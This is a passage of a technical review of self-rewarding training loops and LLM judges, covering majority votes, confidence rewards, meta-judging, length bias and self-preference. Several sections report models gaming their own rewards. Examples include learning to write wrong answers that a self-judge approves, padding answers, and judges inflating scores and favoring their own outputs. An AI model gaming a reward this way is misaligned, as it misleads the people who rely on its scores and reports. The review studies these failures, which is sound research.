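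If the errors have no common direction, quadrupling the batch only doubles their combined size, but it nearly quadruples the useful signal, because that signal has a consistent direction. To test this, Wilson and colleagues scored how closely the updates from several flawed rewards aligned in direction with the update from correct answers. A score of 1 means that, on average over many questions, the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative score means they point in opposing directions.

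| Source of the rewards | Share of rewards that are wrong | Agreement with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, randomly flipped | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, flipped according to answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, flipped according to answer length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The 1.01 is above 1 because of sampling error. This experiment separates random from systematic errors more cleanly than most, because the two middle rows have the same error rate. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model in the table, majority-vote errors behaved like random errors.

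The researchers then trained the larger Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps. In a separate test, the initial model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After majority-vote training, its majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. One test problem appeared in the training collection, but none were chosen for training.

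Even so, training on correct answers produced a better model than majority-vote training. The accuracy of a 64-answer vote on the full test rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after majority-vote training and to 84.5% after training on correct answers. Over the nine steps examined, the voting errors also accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would have.

This may be an early sign of the shared push in Ding's model, but the experiment was too short to show whether a collapse would follow. It also used a Qwen model, and these can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so it is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the votes.

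Wilson and colleagues also found that fixed labels, computed once with the original model, were nearly as accurate as labels from the current model but gave the model much less of the correct update. Shafayat and colleagues saw no such loss in final performance. The best choice may depend on how long training lasts, since the model learns more from current labels at first, but they also make a later collapse more likely.

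### Rewarding confidence directly

A loop can skip the vote and reward the model for its confidence in a single solution. He and colleagues compared several ways to do this. Two of them use the probability that the model gives each successive word of its solution, p₁ to pₙ:

probability reward = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

average log-probability reward = (1/n) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

If every token (a word or part of a word) has a probability of 0.9, the probabilities multiplied together give a 10-token solution a reward of 0.35 and a 100-token solution a reward of 0.00003. The model trained on this reward learned to write very short solutions. Averaging removes the penalty for length, but the model trained on the average raised it by repeating text it could easily predict.

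Majority voting and a reward called *self-certainty* declined more slowly. Self-certainty measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every possible next word the same probability.

Confidence rewards are also more likely than majority votes to produce errors in the same direction. A preference for short or repetitive solutions applies to every question, whereas a wrong majority usually affects only one. In the comparison by Wilson and colleagues, a self-certainty reward scored 0.90, and 0.97 after they corrected for answer length.

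### A proof that the loop converges

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyzed a confidence loop mathematically over many rounds. The reward for answer y to prompt x in round t is its log-probability under the current model:

rₜ(y | x) = log πₜ(y | x)

In each round, the model writes n pairs of answers, and the next model learns from the difference in reward within each pair. The next model also has to stay close to the current one. The training resembles DPO, but it uses both which answer has the higher reward and by how much.

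The analysis depends on a quantity called the *policy condition number*:

κₜ = average over prompts of 1 / πₜ(yₜ* | x)

Here yₜ* is the model's own most likely answer. If this answer has a probability of 50% on every prompt, κ is 2, and if it has a probability of 1%, κ is 100. Long answers can make κ very large. If a model gives each word a probability of at most 90%, a 100-word answer has a probability of at most 0.003%, so κ is at least about 38,000.

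The first result concerns a single round. Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if the new model gives its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less. They prove that, in the hardest cases, the failure rate is at least of the order of:

√( κ₀ · log|Π| / n )

|Π| is the number of models that the training could choose from, and κ₀ belongs to the initial model. With κ₀ = 38,000, a single round can't be reliable in these cases unless it uses far more than 38,000 pairs.

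The threshold of one half matters because models often generate text by taking the most likely next word at each step. Suppose an answer starts with "A" with probability 0.6 and "B" with probability 0.4. After "A", two continuations are equally likely, so each full answer has a probability of 0.3. After "B", only one continuation is possible, so that answer has a probability of 0.4. The word-by-word method chooses "A" and misses the most likely full answer. When one answer has a probability above one half, the method always finds it.

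For T rounds, the researchers prove an upper bound. The share of prompts on which the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of:

1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

The constant c is the lowest probability that any model in the run assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt. The constant γ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely answers. Only the second term in the brackets contains κ₀, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With n = 10,000, κ₀ = 100 and c = 0.01, the second term is 10 after one round, 3.0 after two and 0.9 after three, while the first term stays at 10.

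Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. The bound supports this less strongly than it seems to, because their definition of c includes the initial model. κ₀ therefore can't be larger than 1/c, so the second term is never larger than the first, and the bound can at most halve as the second term disappears. A poor start also lowers c, which permanently raises the first term. The bound is also weak when γ is small, as in the close races that Hwang and colleagues studied.

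Neither result establishes whether the answers are right. The upper bound shows that, with enough data, the final model becomes confident in its own most likely answer. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a model that answers "1" to every question with near certainty meets the guarantee. The theorem also doesn't cover the written grades that Yuan and colleagues used, because a model may give a low grade to an answer to which it assigns a high probability.

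### Sharpening

The theorem builds on 2024 work by Huang, Block and colleagues, who described self-improvement as *sharpening*, in which training moves probability toward the answers a model is already most likely to give. They analyzed a single round of training, and Fu and colleagues extended the analysis to repeated rounds.

He and colleagues show that majority voting and the common confidence rewards all sharpen the initial model. For majority voting, if training continued until the best balance between the reward and the penalty for moving away from the current model, the result would be:

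new odds of the majority answer = old odds · e^(1/β)

As in DPO, β controls how close the model must stay to its reference. With β = 1, one such update raises the probability of a majority answer from 40% to 64%, and a second raises it to 83%, whether or not the answer is correct. The researchers prove that the probability approaches 100% if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely.

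The effect on accuracy therefore depends on how often the answer the model initially favors is right. But the proof treats each question separately, so it doesn't cover the 13 wrong majority answers that other questions helped to correct, or the collapse into a single answer.

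## What happens to the judge when it is retrained on its own verdicts

A model can also label its answers by reading them and writing verdicts, as in the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues. Unlike majority voting, this method can reject an answer that the model gives often. It also works for letters and essays, where no two attempts match. But the same network writes the answers and the verdicts, so each round of training changes the judge, even if the training data contains only answers.

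### Two rounds of self-rewarding

Yuan and colleagues tested how their judge changed by having each version of the model score the same set of answers, which people had already ranked. Of the three iterations they count, only the last two, M2 and M3, trained on the model's own labels.

| | Before the judging examples | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered as people ordered them | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
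| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | – | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length in characters | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The win rate is the share of AlpacaEval requests on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

Over the two rounds, the judge's error rate on a fixed set of cases fell from 21.3% to 18.3%, which counts as self-correction. This 3-point gain in accuracy is small compared with the 13.6 points that the human-checked judging examples had added before the loop began. Chance could also account for much of it, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points if the 541 test examples yielded about as many independent comparisons.

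The judge improved even though the self-made training data contained no examples of judging. The researchers suspect this happened because the model got better at following instructions, including instructions to judge. The wording of the judging instruction also had a large effect on accuracy. Before it had seen any judging examples, the model ordered 65.1% of pairs correctly when told to add up points, but only 26.6% when told to choose one of five described grades.

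The answers improved by human standards too. When the researchers blindly compared answers to 50 instructions, each version beat a baseline model by a wider margin than the version before. Gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning, and accuracy on a school math test fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between M1 and M3. Yuan and colleagues attribute such drops to training prompts that had little to do with the tests. The grading instruction may also have contributed, since its criteria don't include correctness. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematics.

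### Judging the judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) starts from the concern that a loop which trains only on answers will soon exhaust what its judge can teach. Its remedy is to give the model a third role, the *meta-judge*, which evaluates the model's own judgments. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first trained on the judging examples from the earlier experiment. A round works as follows:

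1. The model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. It judges every answer eleven times, each time with a written justification and a score out of five. The average scores determine the preference pairs of answers.
3. For each prompt, the researchers take the answer whose eleven scores vary most.
4. The model compares the judgments of that answer two at a time and says which applied the grading criteria more accurately. It sees every pair in both orders.
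5. A rating system like the one used in chess ranks the judgments. The top and bottom ones become a preference pair of judgments.
6. The model trains on both kinds of pairs with DPO.

If one judgment scores an answer 3 and another scores it 5, and the meta-judge prefers the second, the model learns to write judgments like that one.

The researchers trained on judgments in the first two rounds and only on answers in the last two. For comparison, they ran an ordinary self-rewarding loop from the same starting model. Win rates are again measured against GPT-4 Turbo and corrected for answer length. Agreement with people is the share of pairs, excluding ties, that the judge ordered as people did.

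| Round | Win rate, self-rewarding | Win rate, Meta-Rewarding | Agreement with people, self-rewarding | Agreement with people, Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.5% | 25.5% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 65.0% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 61.6% | 65.2% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 62.2% | 64.8% |

Meta-Rewarding finished almost four points ahead of the baseline, and its answers were still improving when the baseline's had nearly stopped. On the harder Arena-Hard questions, it scored 29.1% and the baseline scored 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the researchers chose the stopping points and length settings separately for each method.

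Over the four rounds, the judge's agreement with people peaked after the second and then fell back to about where it had started. The largest drop came in the third round, when the training data no longer included judgments. The baseline, which never trained on judgments, dropped even more in that round. Training on answers alone can evidently change how a model judges when the judge and generator share a network. The test covered only 190 prompts, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

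The researchers attribute the decline to a growing difference between the model's answers and the human-written ones in the test. If so, the judge may have stayed reliable on the answers it actually scored. They had no human labels for those answers, so they used GPT-4's judgments instead. When the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers by the starting model, GPT-4 agreed with the order 73.5% of the time before the loop and 79.3% after it. The baseline judge reached 78.4%. Both judges therefore came to agree more with GPT-4 but not with the human raters, and the win rates also came from GPT-4.

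### Scores that crowd toward the maximum

The meta-judge got worse quickly. It preferred the judgment with the higher score in 63% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the second, by which point its verdicts could be predicted almost entirely from the scores.

One possible reason for the speed is that DPO tends to magnify a majority in the labels. If 63% of the labels favor the more generous of two judgments and β is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model's odds of writing that judgment have grown about 200-fold. Training stops well before this point, and the selected pairs aren't a random sample of comparisons, but training still pushes the model strongly toward high scores. The trained model then becomes the next meta-judge, and because it has learned to write generous judgments, it will probably also rate them as more accurate.

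Position bias grew as well. When two judgments gave the same score, the meta-judge picked the one listed first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. When the scores differed, the figure rose from 41% to 56%. Showing each pair in both orders limits the harm, because a meta-judge that always picks the first judgment gives each one a win, but such a pair contributes no information. The researchers say this bias hindered further improvement in the third round.

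The judge's average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. A uniform rise would leave the preference pairs unchanged, but a large enough rise can't be uniform because scores are capped at 5. Suppose two answers deserve 3.6 and 4.4. If the judge adds 0.5 to each, they get 4.1 and 4.9 and remain 0.8 apart. If it adds 1.4, both get 5.0, and the loop discards the pair as a tie.

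The judge partly got around this limit by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions asked for whole points. This preserved some distinctions between good answers, but the researchers still report that crowded scores reduced the judge's ability to tell answers apart. The answers themselves also become more alike over the rounds, which adds to the problem.

A model that acts as meta-judge of its own judgments can remove mistakes that vary from one judgment to the next by picking the better of two. But it has no evident way to remove a preference that all eleven judgments share. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists shared model biases among the remaining problems.

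### How a slight preference for length grows

In the original experiment, answers became 42% longer in the first self-labeled round and another 64% longer in the second. A very small bias in the judge can produce this much growth.

Suppose that, of two equally good answers, the judge picks the one that is 10% longer 51% of the time. Suppose also that the lengths of a model's answers to the same prompt vary by about 30%, or more exactly that the logarithm of the length follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s = 0.3. If training reaches the minimum of the DPO loss, then:

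new typical length = old typical length · e^(b·s²/β)

b = log(51/49) / log(1.1) = 0.42

The constant b measures the strength of the bias. With β = 0.1, each round multiplies the typical length by 1.46. Answers that start at 1,092 characters reach about 1,590 after one round and 2,320 after two, compared with 1,552 and 2,552 in the real run. The 51% and 30% figures are invented, so the match with the real run is weak evidence. A developer would need about 10,000 comparisons to tell a 51% preference from an even split, so a routine test of the judge could easily miss the bias.

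The bias in this example never gets stronger, but length keeps growing because the judge compares each answer only with others from the same round. Once the typical answer has 1,590 characters, the same slight preference favors answers of 1,750. Some of the added length may also make answers better. Yuan and colleagues say only that length may have contributed to their model's higher win rates.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* counters growth in answer length with a rule for choosing training pairs. The rule treats answers with nearly the same score as equally good, and a parameter ρ sets how close the scores must be. If the best answer to a prompt scores 4.8 and the worst 3.8, then with ρ = 0.3 the chosen answer is the shortest one that scores at least 4.5, and the rejected answer is the longest one that scores at most 4.1. Average length stayed close to 2,000 characters over four rounds.

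Training still favored longer answers, however. The researchers raised ρ from 0 in the first round to 0.4 in the fourth, where answers would have been 2,212 characters long without the rule instead of 2,003. They also had to discard pairs where the preferred judgment was too long, since the meta-judge favored wordy judgments. A separate 34-billion-parameter reward model did worse than the self-judging model in the first round, with a win rate of 24.6% compared with 27.9%, perhaps because it also had a length bias.

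### Comparing a judge with its previous version

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, tried to detect unreliable labels without any outside judge. They tested models with about 7 billion parameters on five sets of science, common-sense and math questions with known answers. In their main experiments, the model doesn't write its scores. An answer's score is the increase in its log-probability since the start of training:

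score(y) = log πₜ(y) − log π₀(y)

The researchers chose this score because small models judge poorly when they give their verdicts in words. The table gives average accuracy on the five tests, starting from the model trained only on human-written examples.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, self-rewarding | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
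| Llama-2, outside reward model | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3, self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3, self-rewarding with written scores | 80.2% | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3, outside reward model | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

With plain self-rewarding, Llama-2 lost more than nine points, while Llama-3 at first stayed roughly where it was. Llama-3's accuracy then fell to 79.3%, 75.6% and 68.6% over three more rounds. A larger, 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 also lost six points in two rounds.

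Wang and colleagues prove that the plain loop converges, provided each round of training fully minimizes the loss. The labeling step picks the labels that best fit the current model, and the training step fits the model to those labels, so neither step can raise the loss. Like the convergence proof of Fu and colleagues, this proof does not guarantee accuracy.

CREAM adds a penalty for inconsistency. The current model and its predecessor each rank the same five answers to a prompt, which contain ten possible pairs. If the two rankings agree on eight of the ten pairs, the prompt's consistency is 0.8. The average over all prompts is C, and the training loss becomes:

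loss = C · ℓ(w, l) + (1 − C) · ℓ(l, w)

Here ℓ(w, l) is the DPO loss for a pair with winner w and loser l, and ℓ(l, w) is the loss with the label reversed. With C = 1, this is ordinary DPO, which keeps widening the difference between the two answers. With C = 0.8, the loss is lowest when the model implicitly gives the label an 80% chance of being right. With C = 0.5, the labels have no effect.

With CREAM's penalty, Llama-3 improved to 83.7% over three rounds and was still at 82.7% after five. Successive versions of the model also ranked more pairs the same way, 73% and 92% compared with 39% and 46% in the plain loop. The plain loop's rates were lower than two unrelated judges would reach by chance.

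It is less clear that the penalty works by picking out bad labels. If it did, giving each prompt its own consistency should work better than using the average, but that variant reached 82.2% after two rounds, compared with 83.4% for the average. The researchers attribute the gap to noise in estimating a single prompt's consistency from five answers. They also report an average C of 0.39 in the first round of training, so the reversed labels had more weight than the original ones, yet accuracy still rose. Part of the benefit may come from training less forcefully on doubtful labels.

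Comparing a judge's verdicts with those of its previous version can reveal random errors, because the two versions are unlikely to make the same random mistake, but it can't reveal a bias they share. For example, two successive versions could each have an error rate of 28% in different ways. Their mistakes could all be independent, or both versions could misorder the same 20% of answer pairs, perhaps because they favor long answers, and make independent mistakes on 10% of the rest.

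| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each version | 28% | 28% |
| Pairs on which the versions agree | 60% | 86% |
| Errors among those pairs | 13% | 24% |

Keeping only the pairs on which the versions agree would more than halve the error rate when the judges' mistakes are independent, but would barely reduce it when the judges share a bias. CREAM would set C at 0.60 for the judges with independent mistakes and at 0.86 for those with the shared bias. It would therefore give more weight to the labels affected by the shared bias, which are harder to correct.

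The real models were probably closer to the second case. Wang and colleagues report that ranking accuracy never exceeded 70%, even with CREAM. If two versions each get 30% of pairs wrong and disagree on only 8%, they must share at least 26 of the 30 mistakes that each makes per hundred pairs. Comparing the two versions could not reveal these shared mistakes.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of confirmation bias in which models trained in loops that score answers by confidence give too much reward to their confident mistakes. A previous version of the model would agree with the wrong label if it was already confident in the same mistake.

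Some declines in the table, though, were not caused by the judge. With the outside reward model, whose scores the researchers improved using the correct answers, Llama-3 still lost a point in the second round, and its math accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.0%. Repeated preference training can evidently damage a model even with much better labels, so the slight decline under plain self-rewarding in the same round is weak evidence that the judge had deteriorated. Llama-2's collapse is stronger evidence, because Llama-2 kept improving with the outside reward model.

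### Newer models

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and the newer Llama-3 held up longer than Llama-2. Later work shows that the problem persists in better models. Zhou (2026, *More Convincing, Not More Correct*) ran a self-judging loop on Qwen3 models with school math problems. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many mistakes for the judge to catch. The 4-billion-parameter model's judge approved 72% of its answers before the loop and 94% after two rounds, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

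Most of this change seems to have come from the answers, not from a more lenient judge. A copy of the judge frozen before training accepted 65% of the wrong answers at the start and 89% after one round. The accepted mistakes were shorter than before and neatly presented, so length and formatting don't explain the approval. A control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval caused no such rise and improved accuracy by three points.

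A judge's approval rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, which limits this failure when a model is usually right. When Zhou let the 4B model reason in writing, its accuracy was 84% and its approval rate was only 9 points higher. The gap can be largest on difficult tasks, where a model is often wrong.

Changing how the judge reaches its verdict helped far more than asking it to be careful. The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer before judging, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review. It continued to reject the wrong answers when this procedure was used as the training reward. However, the judge could solve about 93% of these problems itself, while the generator was not allowed to reason, so a judge that shares the generator's mistakes would gain much less.

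*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same kind of failure at the end of a long training run in which a model evaluated its own solutions by answering questions about them. Accuracy improved at first, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising, as the model learned to write wrong solutions that got a "Yes" from the evaluator. Including correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

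Many recent methods avoid training a judge on its own verdicts. *EvoLM* (2026) trains one model to write grading criteria and another to answer, but keeps the judge that applies the criteria fixed. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B to answer and to write criteria, while a frozen model with 1.7 billion parameters does the scoring. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) retrains its critic over three rounds, but the critic's reward comes from a larger outside model. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) rewards its judge for writing verdicts that a program can read, so the reward does not directly encourage accuracy.

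The best evidence that retraining a judge can help is the ten-round run by Chu and colleagues, in which the judge's training labels came from two assumptions instead of its own scores. Both assumptions contributed, since dropping the pairs based on one lowered the final average by 1.0 points and dropping those based on the other lowered it by 1.6. The judge also improved on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models. However, it outputs only a number, and the largest models in the experiment had 8 billion parameters. The researchers leave open whether a judge that writes its verdicts and shares its starting network with the generator could improve in the same way.

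## Self-preference and circular measurement of the gains

Researchers often use another AI judge to measure the gains from a labeling loop. The win rates for self-rewarding models, for example, came from GPT-4's judgments. If the measuring judge shares the training judge's preferences, its scores can rise more than the quality of the answers does. Suppose training raises the real quality of a model's answers by 0.3 points on a ten-point scale and also teaches the model to open every answer with a short summary, for which the training judge adds 0.5 points. The training judge then reports a gain of 0.8. A second judge that adds half as much for the summary reports 0.55, and a judge that adds nothing for it reports 0.3. The second judge seems to confirm the first, although almost half of the gain it reports comes from the summaries.

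Gold labels can be partly circular too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) examines AI agents that improve themselves, using gold labels for 54 code directories. Human experts scored 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated against those experts labeled the other 39. Agreement with these labels is therefore mostly agreement with another model, and every judge and agent in the work came from the same model family.

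### Separating earned preference from bias

A judge that prefers its own answers may simply have written better ones. *Self-preference* means rating its own answers above equally good answers by others, so measuring it requires a standard of quality from outside the judge. Suppose a judge compares its own answers to 100 questions with a rival's, and gold labels show which answer is better:

| Gold label | Questions | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the rival's answer |
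|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer is better | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Rival's answer is better | 40 | 16 | 24 |

The judge picks its own answer 70 times, and 54 of those picks are correct. The other 16 are wrong, and in 6 more cases it rejects its own answer when that answer should have won. Overall, it picks its own answer 10 more times than the 60 it should have.

The judge may have made the 16 mistakes because those questions are hard to judge, not because it favors its own answers. To find out, a researcher can replace each of the judge's 40 losing answers with a losing answer from a third model. If the judge picks the third model's answer 14 times, authorship explains only 2 of the 16 mistakes, or 5 percentage points of the error rate on these questions. If it picks that answer 4 times, authorship explains 12 of the mistakes.

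Depending on the measure, the same judge therefore favors itself 70% of the time, by 10 points, 40% of the time when its answer is worse, or by 5 points. Studies have used all four measures, which partly explains why they disagree.

In a basic self-rewarding loop, both answers in a preference pair come from the same model, so the model's preference for its own work can't determine which one it picks. Self-preference can distort the labels when a loop mixes answers from several models, and the reported gains when a judge compares its own answers with another model's.

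### How much of the preference is earned

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare news summaries and found that models better at recognizing their own summaries also favored them more strongly. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning in the 2024 study increased both the recognition and the preference. But early tests of this kind did not establish how often the favored answers were better.

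Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used math, knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, and saw every pair in both orders. The models that answered better again judged better, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

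The researchers examined pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. In math, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answer were correct, yet when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because its answer was seldom the wrong one. For example, if its answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it votes for itself in all 96 and in three of the other four, 97% of its votes for itself are correct. A labeling loop depends on reliable judgments about the questions its model gets wrong, and a high share of correct self-votes doesn't show that the model can make them.

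*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the net excess by subtracting a gold win rate from the win rate a judge gave itself. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a 52.3% win rate against Llama 3.1 70B, slightly below the gold rate of 54.5%. The excess was 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 41.7 points for the smallest version, which has 0.5 billion. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger judges are less biased, whereas Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models favored their own wrong answers more often. Both findings can be true because a stronger model has fewer wrong answers to favor.

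The figure for the smallest model may not reflect bias. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answers 50% of the time. If those answers deserve to win only 8% of comparisons against a much larger rival, random choice alone produces an excess of 42 points.

The gold judgments in this experiment also came from AI models, three of which voted on each pair. When people judged 100 of the pairs, they gave one model a win rate of 63%, close to the 66% from the AI vote, but they agreed with the AI vote on only 74 of the pairs.

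Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced the substitution test from the example above and used it to repeat four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries. Across 37,448 comparisons, judges' general uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those methods had measured. The table covers only cases where the judge's own answer was worse. Its last column subtracts how often the judge picked another model's inferior answer in the same position.

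| Judge and task | Picks its own inferior answer | Excess due to authorship, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, math | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge questions | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, news summaries | 46.8% | −22.2 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Qwen2.5-72B kept a clear preference for its own answers, although the math figure is based on only 20 questions. On summarization, the two GPT models were less likely to pick an inferior summary when it was their own. GPT-5 supplied the gold labels for that task, so its preferences may have affected the result.

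A wrong label does the same damage to a training loop whether the judge favored its own work or was uncertain, but the two causes need different remedies. Switching to a judge from another developer can remove the old judge's preference for its own work. However, if the new judge is equally uncertain, it will make just as many mistakes from uncertainty.

### Newer judges disagree about the direction

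*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of nearly equal quality. Two AI judges scored 20 models' answers to 100 user requests, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. They counted how often each model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when neither was its own.

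By this measure, eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three were neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

The subtraction is meant to cancel general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, but it can't do this fully. In the baseline pairs, the designated answer is equally likely to be the shorter or the longer one, so a judge that always picks the longer answer scores about 50%. If that judge also writes long answers, it will pick its own far more than 50% of the time, and the difference will count as self-preference.

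*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question with their authorship hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. The difference ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

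Part of this difference comes from the other judges. A judge that moves its own answer up by x positions pushes the other seven down by an average of x/7. If all eight judges do this, the measured difference is 8x/7, so 1.22 corresponds to a shift of about 1.07 positions. Most of the effect remains, but the comparison shows only that the judges differ. The doctors' review of the answers was incomplete, so a judge that ranks its own answer unusually high could still be right.

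A simple win rate is a poor measure of self-preference, as the results for Claude Opus 5 show. It ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the eight judges together also ranked its answers first by a wide margin. Its self-preference was 0.97 positions, below the average.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each selected 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, and repeated the task 30 times. All ten then scored every selection with its source hidden. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers controlled for the quality of each model's selections and how generously each judge scored, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the remaining difference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

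Judges gave the same selection 0.43 points more when told it was their own rather than another language model's, whether or not that was true. In a second experiment, with research proposals, such labels, true or false, also changed the overall score, by about 0.2 points out of 10, although proposals labeled as the judge's own scored slightly lower on feasibility.

Ansari and colleagues got a different result when they revealed authorship, with self-preference falling slightly from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on the same 200 questions. They gave the models' names, whereas Chae and colleagues used phrases such as "your own selection", and a model may not connect its product name with itself. The disagreement about blind judging may come from the material, since medical answers reflect a model's style and its ideas of what a good answer contains far more than a list of ready-made story elements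 does.

### Limits on debiasing a judge

Part of the preference seems to come from style. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite the competing answers in a common style, the net excess for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

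The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before a verdict reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and that models trained to reason at length chose them least often. Using the substitution test, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped some judges but increased self-preference in Qwen models.

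Stronger interventions can reverse good judgments along with bad ones. Barzdukas and colleagues added a fixed vector to Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations while it compared its news summaries with those of GPT-3.5. Three of their four vectors reversed 97% of the model's undeserved votes for itself. They also reversed 47% to 93% of its deserved votes for itself and 20% to 50% of its correct votes for GPT-3.5.

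A judge can become less biased toward itself while its labels stay as inaccurate as before or get much worse. The judge in the example above made 22 mistakes in 100 comparisons, giving itself 16 undeserved wins and overlooking 6 deserved ones. The vector that did least harm to deserved votes would leave 0.5 of the undeserved wins, but the judge would also lose 25 of its 54 deserved wins and 12 of its 24 correct votes for the rival. If it still overlooked the same 6 wins, it would make about 44 mistakes. Training the judge with DPO reversed 49% of the undeserved votes and a much smaller share of the correct ones, which would leave the total at 22.

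### Judges related to the training judge

A model used as a judge can favor a model that learned from it, even when the judge didn't write the answers it is judging. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

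The leakage score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average of the win rates that both judges in a pair give that student. If GPT-4o gives its student 62% and Gemini gives the same student 38%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 12 points, or 24%, above it. The score is the mean of this percentage excess for the two judges.

| How the judge is related to the source of the training answers | Leakage score |
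|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The source is a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The source is a student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same product series | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for students based on Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the original sources. Leakage isn't universal, since the pairing of GPT-4o with Llama scored about zero. Both high-scoring pairings included Gemini.

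A judge evidently doesn't need to recognize a related model's answers to prefer their style. The judges could not reliably recognize their students' answers, but a small text classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. In a later version of the test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

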